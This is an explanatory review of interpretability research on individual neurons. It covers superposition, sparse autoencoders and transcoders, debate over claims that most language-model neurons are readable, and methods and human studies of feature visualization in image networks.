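The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues published another puzzling case from the same network, in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a group of dog detectors. The deepest layers seemed even harder to interpret. Researchers thought people could understand only about 5 percent of the neurons in the last layer, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网.

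The leading explanation was superposition, a hypothesis that researchers at Anthropic developed in 2022 with very small networks. It holds that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons if it spreads each concept over several neurons. Suppose that a network has four neurons, n1 to n4, and must recognize six things. With one neuron for each, it could recognize only four. But there are six ways to choose two neurons out of four, so each thing can have its own pair:

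| Picture shows | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Palm tree | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Teapot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron in the next layer can detect cat faces by computing max(0, n1 + n2 − 1), which is 1 for a cat face and 0 for each of the other five things. Five similar neurons can detect the rest. The detectors fail when things appear together. If a picture shows a cat's face in front of a bridge, all four neurons have an activation of 1, and all six detectors turn on. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together.

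In this network, n1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and violins. The grouping is arbitrary, because the network would work equally well if car fronts and teapots were swapped. The top-activating examples of n1 would be accurate, but they wouldn't help anyone understand the network until the pairs had been worked out.

Neurons in language models got low scores for interpretability, which seemed to fit the hypothesis. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which according to Cammarata means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata started OpenAI's project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The project found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

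### Sparse autoencoders and their defects

If a network spreads its concepts over many neurons, a second network might be able to separate them again. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) pursued this idea. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations a into a longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

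f = ReLU(E · a + e)

â = D · f + d

Training adjusts the weights E and D and the biases e and d to minimize

‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the features)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps most features at zero. For the four-neuron network, an autoencoder with six features could use one for each pair of neurons. A cat face would then turn on one feature, whereas an autoencoder that merely copied the neurons would need two. If each feature's output weights have length 1, the second term is λ · 1.41 for the single feature and λ · 2 for the two copied neurons, so training favors the feature for cat faces.

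Anthropic soon reported that such features were much easier to interpret than neurons. Olah said that superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem", and *what are polysemantic neurons* quotes this remark alongside other researchers' doubts.

One doubt was how much of the model the autoencoders leave out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated the damage from inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer. The model then usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that published results made the damage look small because they reported the rise in loss on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, since a model that is already good needs far more training to improve further. Tracing a circuit also requires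 inserting autoencoders in several layers at once, which can do more damage.

The features may also reflect the autoencoder more than the model. 雷峰网 reports that in Cammarata's own experiments, autoencoder features responded to several times as broad a range of inputs as the original neurons did.

### A second look at InceptionV1

In October 2026 Cammarata withdrew the case for superposition that he had helped make. In an essay, he argues that researchers had misread both famous examples from InceptionV1. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who praised the essay.

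Cammarata works at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are readable. According to Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), the company sells interpretability through software interfaces and deployments at large firms, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in early 2026. The studies by Tigges, Shilov and their colleagues also come from Goodfire.

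On the new reading, unit 4e:55 detects V shapes. 雷峰网 lists a fox's pointed face, a flame, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat among the things that activate it. The flame and the water jets are the strongest evidence for this reading, because "cats and cars" doesn't explain them. Round things, such as balls and wheels, have the opposite effect on the neuron. They are weaker evidence about what the network uses, because InceptionV1's ReLUs turn negative sums into zero, so the neuron sends later layers the same output for a ball as for anything else that leaves it off.

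Cammarata blames the original mistake partly on the synthesized images that researchers used to interpret neurons. Cats and dogs are so common in the training photographs that images synthesized to strongly activate a neuron tended to include whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron detected.

Cammarata's team traced gradients and ablated parts of the circuit, and found that the supposed dog detectors respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. This would be superposition only if some later neuron recovered the car from that particular combination of neurons, and Cammarata found none that does. He says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print.

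He attributes the disorder in the deep layers to flaws in the network's design, and thinks weak tools made it look worse. When he adopted design improvements that other researchers had since introduced for better learning, without changing the network's size or training data, he found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

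As a stress test, he retrained InceptionV1 with one early layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, these ten should have been arbitrary mixtures. 雷峰网 reports that all ten were clear but broader than before. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always leads to superposition. But superposition should help most with concepts that rarely appear, and curves appear in almost every photograph. In the four-neuron example, this would be like a collection in which cats, bridges and teapots nearly always appear together, so sharing neurons would cause constant errors. Rare concepts, such as the many people and places a language model represents, would be a better test.

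### Neurons in current language models

In recent language models, a neuron's activation can be negative or positive, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He found similar results in much larger models, and he stresses that the figures are rough.

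In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more detailed study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

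So most of the expert neurons contribute little to most predictions, and someone studying a neuron can focus on its strong activations. But Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders also applies here. In a strong model, a 2.9 percent rise in loss could correspond to a lot of training.

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouping its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues had already used a similar method in *PURE* (2024) to split polysemantic neurons into several "virtual" neurons, each with its own circuit. Tigges and colleagues found that most of the neurons in Qwen had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for "tornado". They accept that some neurons are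 polysemantic, but they found the number of modes small enough to list.

They then used AI agents to write descriptions and tested these in three ways. One was the detection test against random text, which had 95 percent accuracy. In another, a model used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

The remaining test gives the best evidence that the descriptions matter to the model's behavior. The researchers ablated a neuron, replaced its real activations with simulated ones, and measured how much of the added loss this removed. Suppose ablating the neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and a simulation could remove at most 0.008 of that. The average result of 73 percent would then mean removing about 0.006. But a correlation score can be high even if the errors occur where the model depends on the neuron. The test covered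 only strong activations, however, so it gives little evidence about weaker ones.

### What a neuron contributes

An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore interpreted neurons by what they add as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, though the inputs look unrelated. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name.

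Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to express in words what neurons add. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Under superposition, n1 in the four-neuron example would have to promote cat faces, car fronts and violins together, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong ones. If language models worked that way, mixed contributions should be common.

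The lens may miss some of the mixing, because each of its directions corresponds to a single token and captures only a small part of a concept's representation. For example, a neuron could add "John" along with something no single word expresses. Still, this result comes from Anthropic's fellowship program rather than Goodfire, and it doesn't depend on judging whether a set of example texts belongs together.

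Two further objections to studying single neurons were that representations seem to change from layer to layer and that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread out, since making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) applies the same approach to safety work.

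### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

If neurons were the wrong units, the features learned by a second network should differ from neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked this for 13 public transcoders, which imitate MLP layers using a dictionary of features. For each feature, they looked for a neuron with nearly the same input and output weights, and they called the features that had a match "neuron features".

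In the late layers of Gemma models, neuron features made up 5.9 percent of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37.1 percent for the largest. They were active far more often than other features, so they accounted for 57.9 and 82.8 percent of all feature activations, respectively. In the early layers of some models, their share was close to zero, and the researchers suspect that neurons there are more polysemantic.

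Neuron features were also more reproducible than the other features in the dictionary. In a comparison of two training runs of a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features in one run had a close match in the other, but only about 2,200 of the remaining 24,000 did. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe something real, since there can be several good ways to divide up the same activations, but it is hard to defend as the unit in which the model computes.

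Shabalin and Piotrowski next replaced an MLP layer with either a transcoder or the layer's own strongest neurons. At first the neurons did worse in every respect. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a simple linear correction for what the neurons left out. With this correction, the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original than the transcoder did, although the transcoder still reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Part of what a transcoder reproduces accurately therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

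Transcoders were much better at detecting very specific things. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best indicated it. In the text that activated them most, the features were responding to the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while the neurons almost never were. In a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the neurons responded to the phrase in 20.1 percent of cases. Someone who wants to find every mention of a particular phrase may therefore still prefer a transcoder, even if neurons are closer to what the model computes.

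Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that superposition occurs in a transformer's residual stream but not in its neurons. One reason is that the residual stream has much less room. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Another reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, sparse autoencoders could still be useful for the residual stream, where no activation function singles out the individual numbers.

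### What counts as one job

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

Whether a neuron has several jobs depends largely on what counts as a single job. Cammarata explains most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to new, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 雷峰网 gives another example, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers starts responding to yellow things, round things and animals in flower fields,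 and eventually to broccoli.

Each step makes sense, but a chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two things. Bolukbasi and colleagues also showed that people easily find patterns, even in random directions in BERT. Cammarata's best answer is that he can follow a neuron through training and see whether it acquired its branches in the proposed order, a test that an explanation invented afterward could fail. The 90 percent estimate would mean more if the same audit also included artificial neurons made by merging the examples of two real ones. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a separate labeling study to test the estimate.

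Whether a neuron has one job or several also depends on the definition. The "John" neuron has two jobs if we go by what activates it and one if we go by the word it adds. Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on choices such as whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. He considers why things share a neuron more important than the count. That is reasonable for someone who wants to predict a model's behavior, because only a coherent grouping gives a clue about new inputs.

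### Weak activations

Neurons seem easiest to interpret at their strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines of the period, which he sees as related offshoots.

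Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the difference by testing whether examples that activate one unit can be told apart from examples that activate others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range. Researchers who look at typical activations will therefore find more polysemantic neurons than those who look at the strongest ones, even in the same model.

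Researchers justify ignoring weak activations by showing that loss rises only slightly when they remove them, but that result depends partly on which neurons they count. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, every token also passes through a shared expert, whose neurons they left untouched. According to inneratom-ai, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons when the shared expert is included, rather than 7.8 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12 percent was enough to stay within the same limit on loss.

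The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons responded strongly to only a few kinds of token, partly because the router sent them only certain tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. But inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model from Goodfire's study, where the router depends less on which token it receives.

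An average loss can also hide serious damage in rare cases. If all tokens start with the same loss, and removing weak activations triples it on one token in 1,000 without changing the rest, the average rises by only 0.2 percent. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a similar concern about Goodfire's choice of texts and asks for tests on nonsense, on prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Unexpected behavior in such cases was one of the original reasons for studying a model's internals.

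### Combinations of neurons

Even if every neuron had one clear job, a single prediction might involve too many of them for anyone to follow. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share. Across the Gemma 3 models, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply. The same happened in all four families of ordinary, or dense, models:

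| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that individual neurons are readable, since each neuron can be readable even when there are very many of them, but they limit what follows from that claim. The circuit of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement accounts for the choice between two verb forms, whereas the numbers in the table concern the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

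Some computations also exist only in a combination of neurons. Shilov and colleagues cite a group of 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that adds numbers in base 10. The neurons respond to numbers in repeating patterns of different lengths. Suppose, for example, that one neuron distinguishes odd numbers from even ones and a few others give the remainder after division by 5. Together they determine the last digit, but none of them does so alone. Describing each neuron separately wouldn't show how the model combines them. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the similar assumption that a large enough catalog of features would completely describe a model.

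According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. He objects that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata agrees that his findings are not a full solution and that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

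The search by Shilov and colleagues gives a more concrete measure for one model. They used ten million prompts to find groups of up to 128 neurons that work together, and tested the groups on ten million more. A group counted as explaining a prompt if the prediction changed when they removed the group, but stayed the same when they kept it and removed nearly all the other neurons in the same layers. For 10.3 percent of the new prompts, some group explained the contribution of at least one layer. The figure fell to 8.7 percent for at least four layers and 3.3 percent for at least twelve. The search may have missed some groups, but the remaining prompts may also involve computations that no small group of neurons performs.

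## Synthesizing images that make a neuron respond

Activation maximization builds a new image that makes a neuron respond. For image networks, researchers also call this feature visualization. Searching existing photographs can't separate things that always appear together. If every dog's eye in a collection is part of a dog's face, a neuron's top-activating photographs look the same whether it responds to the eye or to the whole face.

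### Following the gradient uphill

The procedure is a variant of the search used for inversion:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the neuron's activation a with respect to every pixel. The weights stay fixed.
3. Change the image x by a small step along the gradient, x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
4. Pull the image back within chosen limits. Alternatively, subtract a penalty for unnatural images from the activation before computing the gradient.
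5. Repeat from step 2. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000 rounds, and *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560.

In the small network, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) has a gradient of (1, −1) whenever it is on. Suppose the search starts at (1, 0.5) with a step size of 1, and both inputs must lie between 0 and 3. The first step leads to (2, −0.5), which the limits turn into (2, 0). The second leads to (3, −1), which becomes (3, 0), and there the search ends. Other constraints give other answers for the same neuron:

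| Constraint | Best input for h1 | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs between 0 and 3 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Length of the input at most 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 |
| Between 0 and 3, with a penalty of 0.25·(x1 − x2)² | (2, 0), (3, 1) and all inputs between them | 2 |
| Between 0 and 3, with x2 always half of x1 | (3, 1.5) | 1.5 |

If the inputs are the brightness of two pixels, the second row contains a pixel darker than black, which no photograph has. Raising x2 always lowers the neuron's activation, but the last row suggests that the neuron responds to a grey second pixel. The grey comes entirely from the constraint. Real visualizations have the same problem, which is harder to notice because nobody knows beforehand what the neuron responds to.

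The search can also fail to start. At (1, 2), the neuron is off and its gradient is zero, so the image never changes. In a deep network, a neuron's activation has many local peaks, and different starting images can lead to different ones.

The target can also be an entire layer. DeepDream, a related technique, maximizes the sum of a layer's squared activations. When the target is a category, maximizing its logit gives better-looking images than maximizing its probability. This may be because a search can raise the probability by suppressing rival categories or, as *Feature Visualization* also suggests, because the softmax makes the search harder.

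### Why the first results look like noise

Without constraints, the search produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron very strongly. One reason is the number of pixels. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the gradient for each has an average size of 0.01, then changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation adds about 15 to it, as long as the gradient stays roughly the same. The change to any one pixel is too small to see, but the effects add up, which is also why a tiny change was enough to make VGG-16 classify a panda as a fur hat.

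The network's layout adds to the problem. Pooling layers, and convolutional layers that skip positions, pass more gradient to some pixels than to their neighbors, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important cause of the noise but says researchers don't fully understand it.

The most direct remedy is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did for inversion, or to blur the image after every step. Both methods also weaken real edges, which many neurons detect.

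Random transformations avoid this drawback. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly. A noise pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel no longer activates the neuron after a small shift, but an eye or a wheel still does. In *Feature Visualization*, each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

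### Adjusting waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves. Broad waves make up large areas of light and shade, and fine waves make up edges and texture. Natural images contain much more of the broad waves, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert scale the waves to make the broad ones change faster, then let the search adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel.

A two-pixel image has only two waves, a shared level c and a contrast f, so x1 = c + f and x2 = c − f. Near (3, 1), the output y of the small network rises fastest if the pixels change in the direction (1, −3), which brightens the first and darkens the second. If the program doubles the scale of the shared level, so that x1 = 2c + f and x2 = 2c − f, the steepest direction becomes (−1, −3), which darkens both. Both directions raise y, but a step of the same length adds half as much contrast in the second direction as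 in the first.

The scaling changes the path the search takes but not the location of the peaks, so it may change which peak the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also favors smoother images.

By 2023 this recipe no longer worked well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that images synthesized for a vision transformer had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude (strength) of every wave at its average over ImageNet photographs, so the search can change only each wave's phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. They left the phase free because people recognize objects mainly by phase.

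MACO needs only two random changes per step, added noise and a random crop. Fel and colleagues used it to synthesize images for 500 categories and showed them to six other classifiers. For images made with one ResNet, the other classifiers recognized the category in 82 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 20 to 64 percent for the older method. Images that several networks recognize probably contain more than noise specific to one network. On one transformer, however, removing the crops and the noise raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7, so the most plausible images produced much weaker responses than less plausible ones.

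### Borrowing from real images

A stronger way to keep images natural is to restrict the search to images that another model can produce. In 2016 Anh Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusts these numbers instead of the pixels, and the gradient passes back through both networks. The results look almost like photographs, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it is hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the generator. The last row of the table for h1 shows a small example of this problem, using a generator that can only produce images whose second pixel is half as bright as the first.

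*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activation statistics match those of real reference images, rather than one that maximizes an activation. The references for a category are random training photographs of it, and those for an internal neuron are the image patches that activate it most. For every channel in a few layers, the program sorts the synthesized image's activations at all positions and compares them with the sorted activations from the references.

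Suppose a channel detects dogs' noses and has activations of 2, 0, 9 and 7 at four positions in the synthesized image, and 0, 1, 0 and 8 in the reference. Sorted, the two lists are (0, 2, 7, 9) and (0, 0, 1, 8), so the 9 should become 8 and the 7 should become 1, which leads the search to remove the second nose. Older methods often fill an image with copies of one object, because each copy raises the activation further. Sorting ignores position, so the nose may appear anywhere.

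For internal neurons, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the target neuron, computed with relevance propagation. Without this weighting, the image synthesized for a neuron that responds to birds' beaks might include grass because the birds in the reference images were standing on it.

CLIP identified the category of 66.6 percent of the images VITAL made for a ResNet-50, compared with 12.9 percent for MACO and 69.1 percent for real photographs. But VITAL searches for images that resemble photographs of the category, so a recognizable result may show what those photographs have in common and reveal little about which parts of them the classifier needs.

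The latest methods use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce an image that strongly activates the chosen neurons. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue against this approach because a prompt can express only what words can describe. Their method, EnergyDPS, pushes the image along the gradient of the activation at every denoising step, without using text.

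The aim is to draw samples from a modified version of the distribution of natural images instead of finding one peak:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of an image under the diffusion model, s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly the sampling favors high activations. Suppose that 99 percent of images have an activation of 0 and 1 percent have an activation of 5. With β = 0, the samples are ordinary images. Images with an activation of 5 make up 60 percent of the samples with β = 1 and 99.6 percent with β = 2. Sampling with a moderate β therefore produces typical images that activate the neuron, whereas a search for the single highest activation may produce an atypical image.

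Zhou and colleagues applied this method to features a transcoder had learned from the vision network DINOv3. They acknowledge that the method is slow, and that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) instead synthesizes images for features inside a diffusion model.

### Several images for one neuron

One synthesized image may show only one of the things that activate a neuron. In *Feature Visualization*, the image for one channel of InceptionV1 seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. To find out what else activated it, the researchers synthesized several images at once and rewarded them for being different:

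objective = sum of the activations − sum over all pairs of images of cos(G, G′)

G is a table with one entry for each pair of channels in a layer. To compute an entry, the two channels' activations are multiplied at each position and the products are added up, so the entry is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. The cosine of two such tables is 1 if their entries are in the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common.

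Suppose a neuron computes the larger of two pixel values, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 3. The images (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3) all give the highest activation, and a single search returns one of them. A search for two dissimilar images returns (3, 0) and (0, 3) because their cosine similarity is 0, compared with 0.71 for (3, 0) and (3, 3).

Some of the new images for the InceptionV1 channel had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had a furry texture. The photographs that activated the channel most fit this broader description and included a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur.

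The reward for difference can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, and it doesn't always divide the images sensibly. For a channel that responds to balls, the images mixed features of soccer, golf and tennis balls. Even with a good set of images, the reader has to work out what they share, as with the puzzling mix of cats, foxes and cars that this method produced for unit 4e:55.

### Whether the images help people

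If synthesized images show what a neuron responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that activated a channel very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly.

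Ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time when the examples were synthesized images. When the examples were real photographs, included only as a simple baseline, they chose correctly 92 percent of the time and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. Without examples, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72 percent with synthesized images and 91 percent with photographs, and experts did no better than laypeople. Using channels that looked especially easy to interpret did not help significantly.

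Real photographs have an advantage in this test because the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural pictures. They also made the test as easy as they could by taking the two new photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range.

The main argument for synthesized images is that they separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a test where this should matter. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy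 with the higher activation.

| Examples shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesized images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthesized images | 66 to 67% |

Each condition had 50 participants. A rule that ignored the channel and always chose the copy with the main object more visible was right 63 percent of the time. The synthesized images therefore helped a little, but they didn't help people understand causes any better than photographs did. The squares had a fixed size and often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered, which limits how precise an understanding the test could detect.

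Both experiments used a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task with nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network, and no newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People did worse with synthesized images than with photographs for every network where the researchers compared the two. The researchers didn't synthesize images for the transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method.

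The accuracy depended heavily on using photographs that produced extreme activations. For two of the networks, the researchers also chose the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, and accuracy with synthesized images fell almost to chance. People had learned something about the strongest responses but very little about slightly weaker ones.

Even the high scores may overstate what people understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that participants can sometimes solve this task by elimination. If the weakly activating examples all show corn and one of the two new pictures also shows corn, a participant can infer that the other is correct without knowing what the unit detects.

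Newer methods get better results, though the tests vary in how informative they are. The most useful of the newer results comes from a version of the occlusion test, because participants had to predict what the network would do. Fel and colleagues ran it with 174 people and units from the output layers of three networks. People chose correctly more often with MACO's images than with the older ones, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

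Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well each image matched a category's name or a neuron's top-activating patches. VITAL scored far higher than MACO, but its search had used such patches as the target for internal neurons. In a harder task, participants described images of categories in their own words, without hints, and their descriptions of VITAL's images were closest to the correct names.

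Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models rate from 1 to 4 how clearly sets of images for 100 features expressed a shared idea. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO. Both methods' images activated the features to a similar degree, so weaker activation does not explain why the EnergyDPS images were clearer. But the raters could not tell whether a clearly expressed idea was wrong about the feature.

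### Different routes through the network

A synthesized image can strongly activate a neuron for different reasons than a photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for this in InceptionV1. They synthesized images for the categories in the last layer, where it is known what each unit should detect, and compared the activations that these images and photographs produced in each earlier layer. If a synthesized image for "cat" represents how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units in those layers as photographs of cats do.

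The similarity score is scaled so that 1 is the average similarity between photographs of the same category and 0 is the average between photographs of different categories. Suppose the activations in some layer have an average correlation of 0.5 for two cat photographs and 0.3 for a cat and an airplane. If the synthesized cat and a real cat have a correlation of 0.32, the score is (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

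Through the first two thirds of the network, the scores were close to 0. A synthesized cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of pizza. The scores rose only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers are expected, because a synthesized image can show a cat in different colors and textures from a photograph. Low scores in the middle layers are harder to explain, because researchers had described many of the units there as detectors of object parts. The test covers only one network and one method from 2017, so it doesn't show whether networks process images from MACO, VITAL or a diffusion model more like photographs.

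Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that no better search can remove. Suppose that someone knows the inputs that give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and both of these values. What follows about its activation on another input? Three linear neurons with inputs between 0 and 3 show how little:

| Neuron | Highest, at (3, 0) | Lowest, at (0, 3) | At (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 + 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
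| 1.9·x1 − 0.1·x2 + 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 0.1·x1 − 1.9·x2 + 5.7 | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |

A perfect visualization would be identical for all three. Someone who always guessed the midpoint, 3, would never be off by more than half the range. The theorem shows that for neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error. Nor can such a method guarantee a correct answer about whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Further assumptions make the extremes more informative. If the neuron has only one input and is linear, the extremes determine its activation for every input. If its activation can change only slowly, inputs close to the one that maximizes it must also have high activations.

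This result concerns only the worst case, as does the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations misleading while hardly changing its behavior on natural images.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the technique never claimed it was sufficient. *Feature Visualization* states that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". It recommends using the images to form a guess and then checking it against dataset examples, as with the dog fur. The theorem doesn't apply to this combination, because examples from a neuron's whole range supply the values between the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues accept much of this, and still consider the images useful for exploration, though not for confirming a hypothesis.

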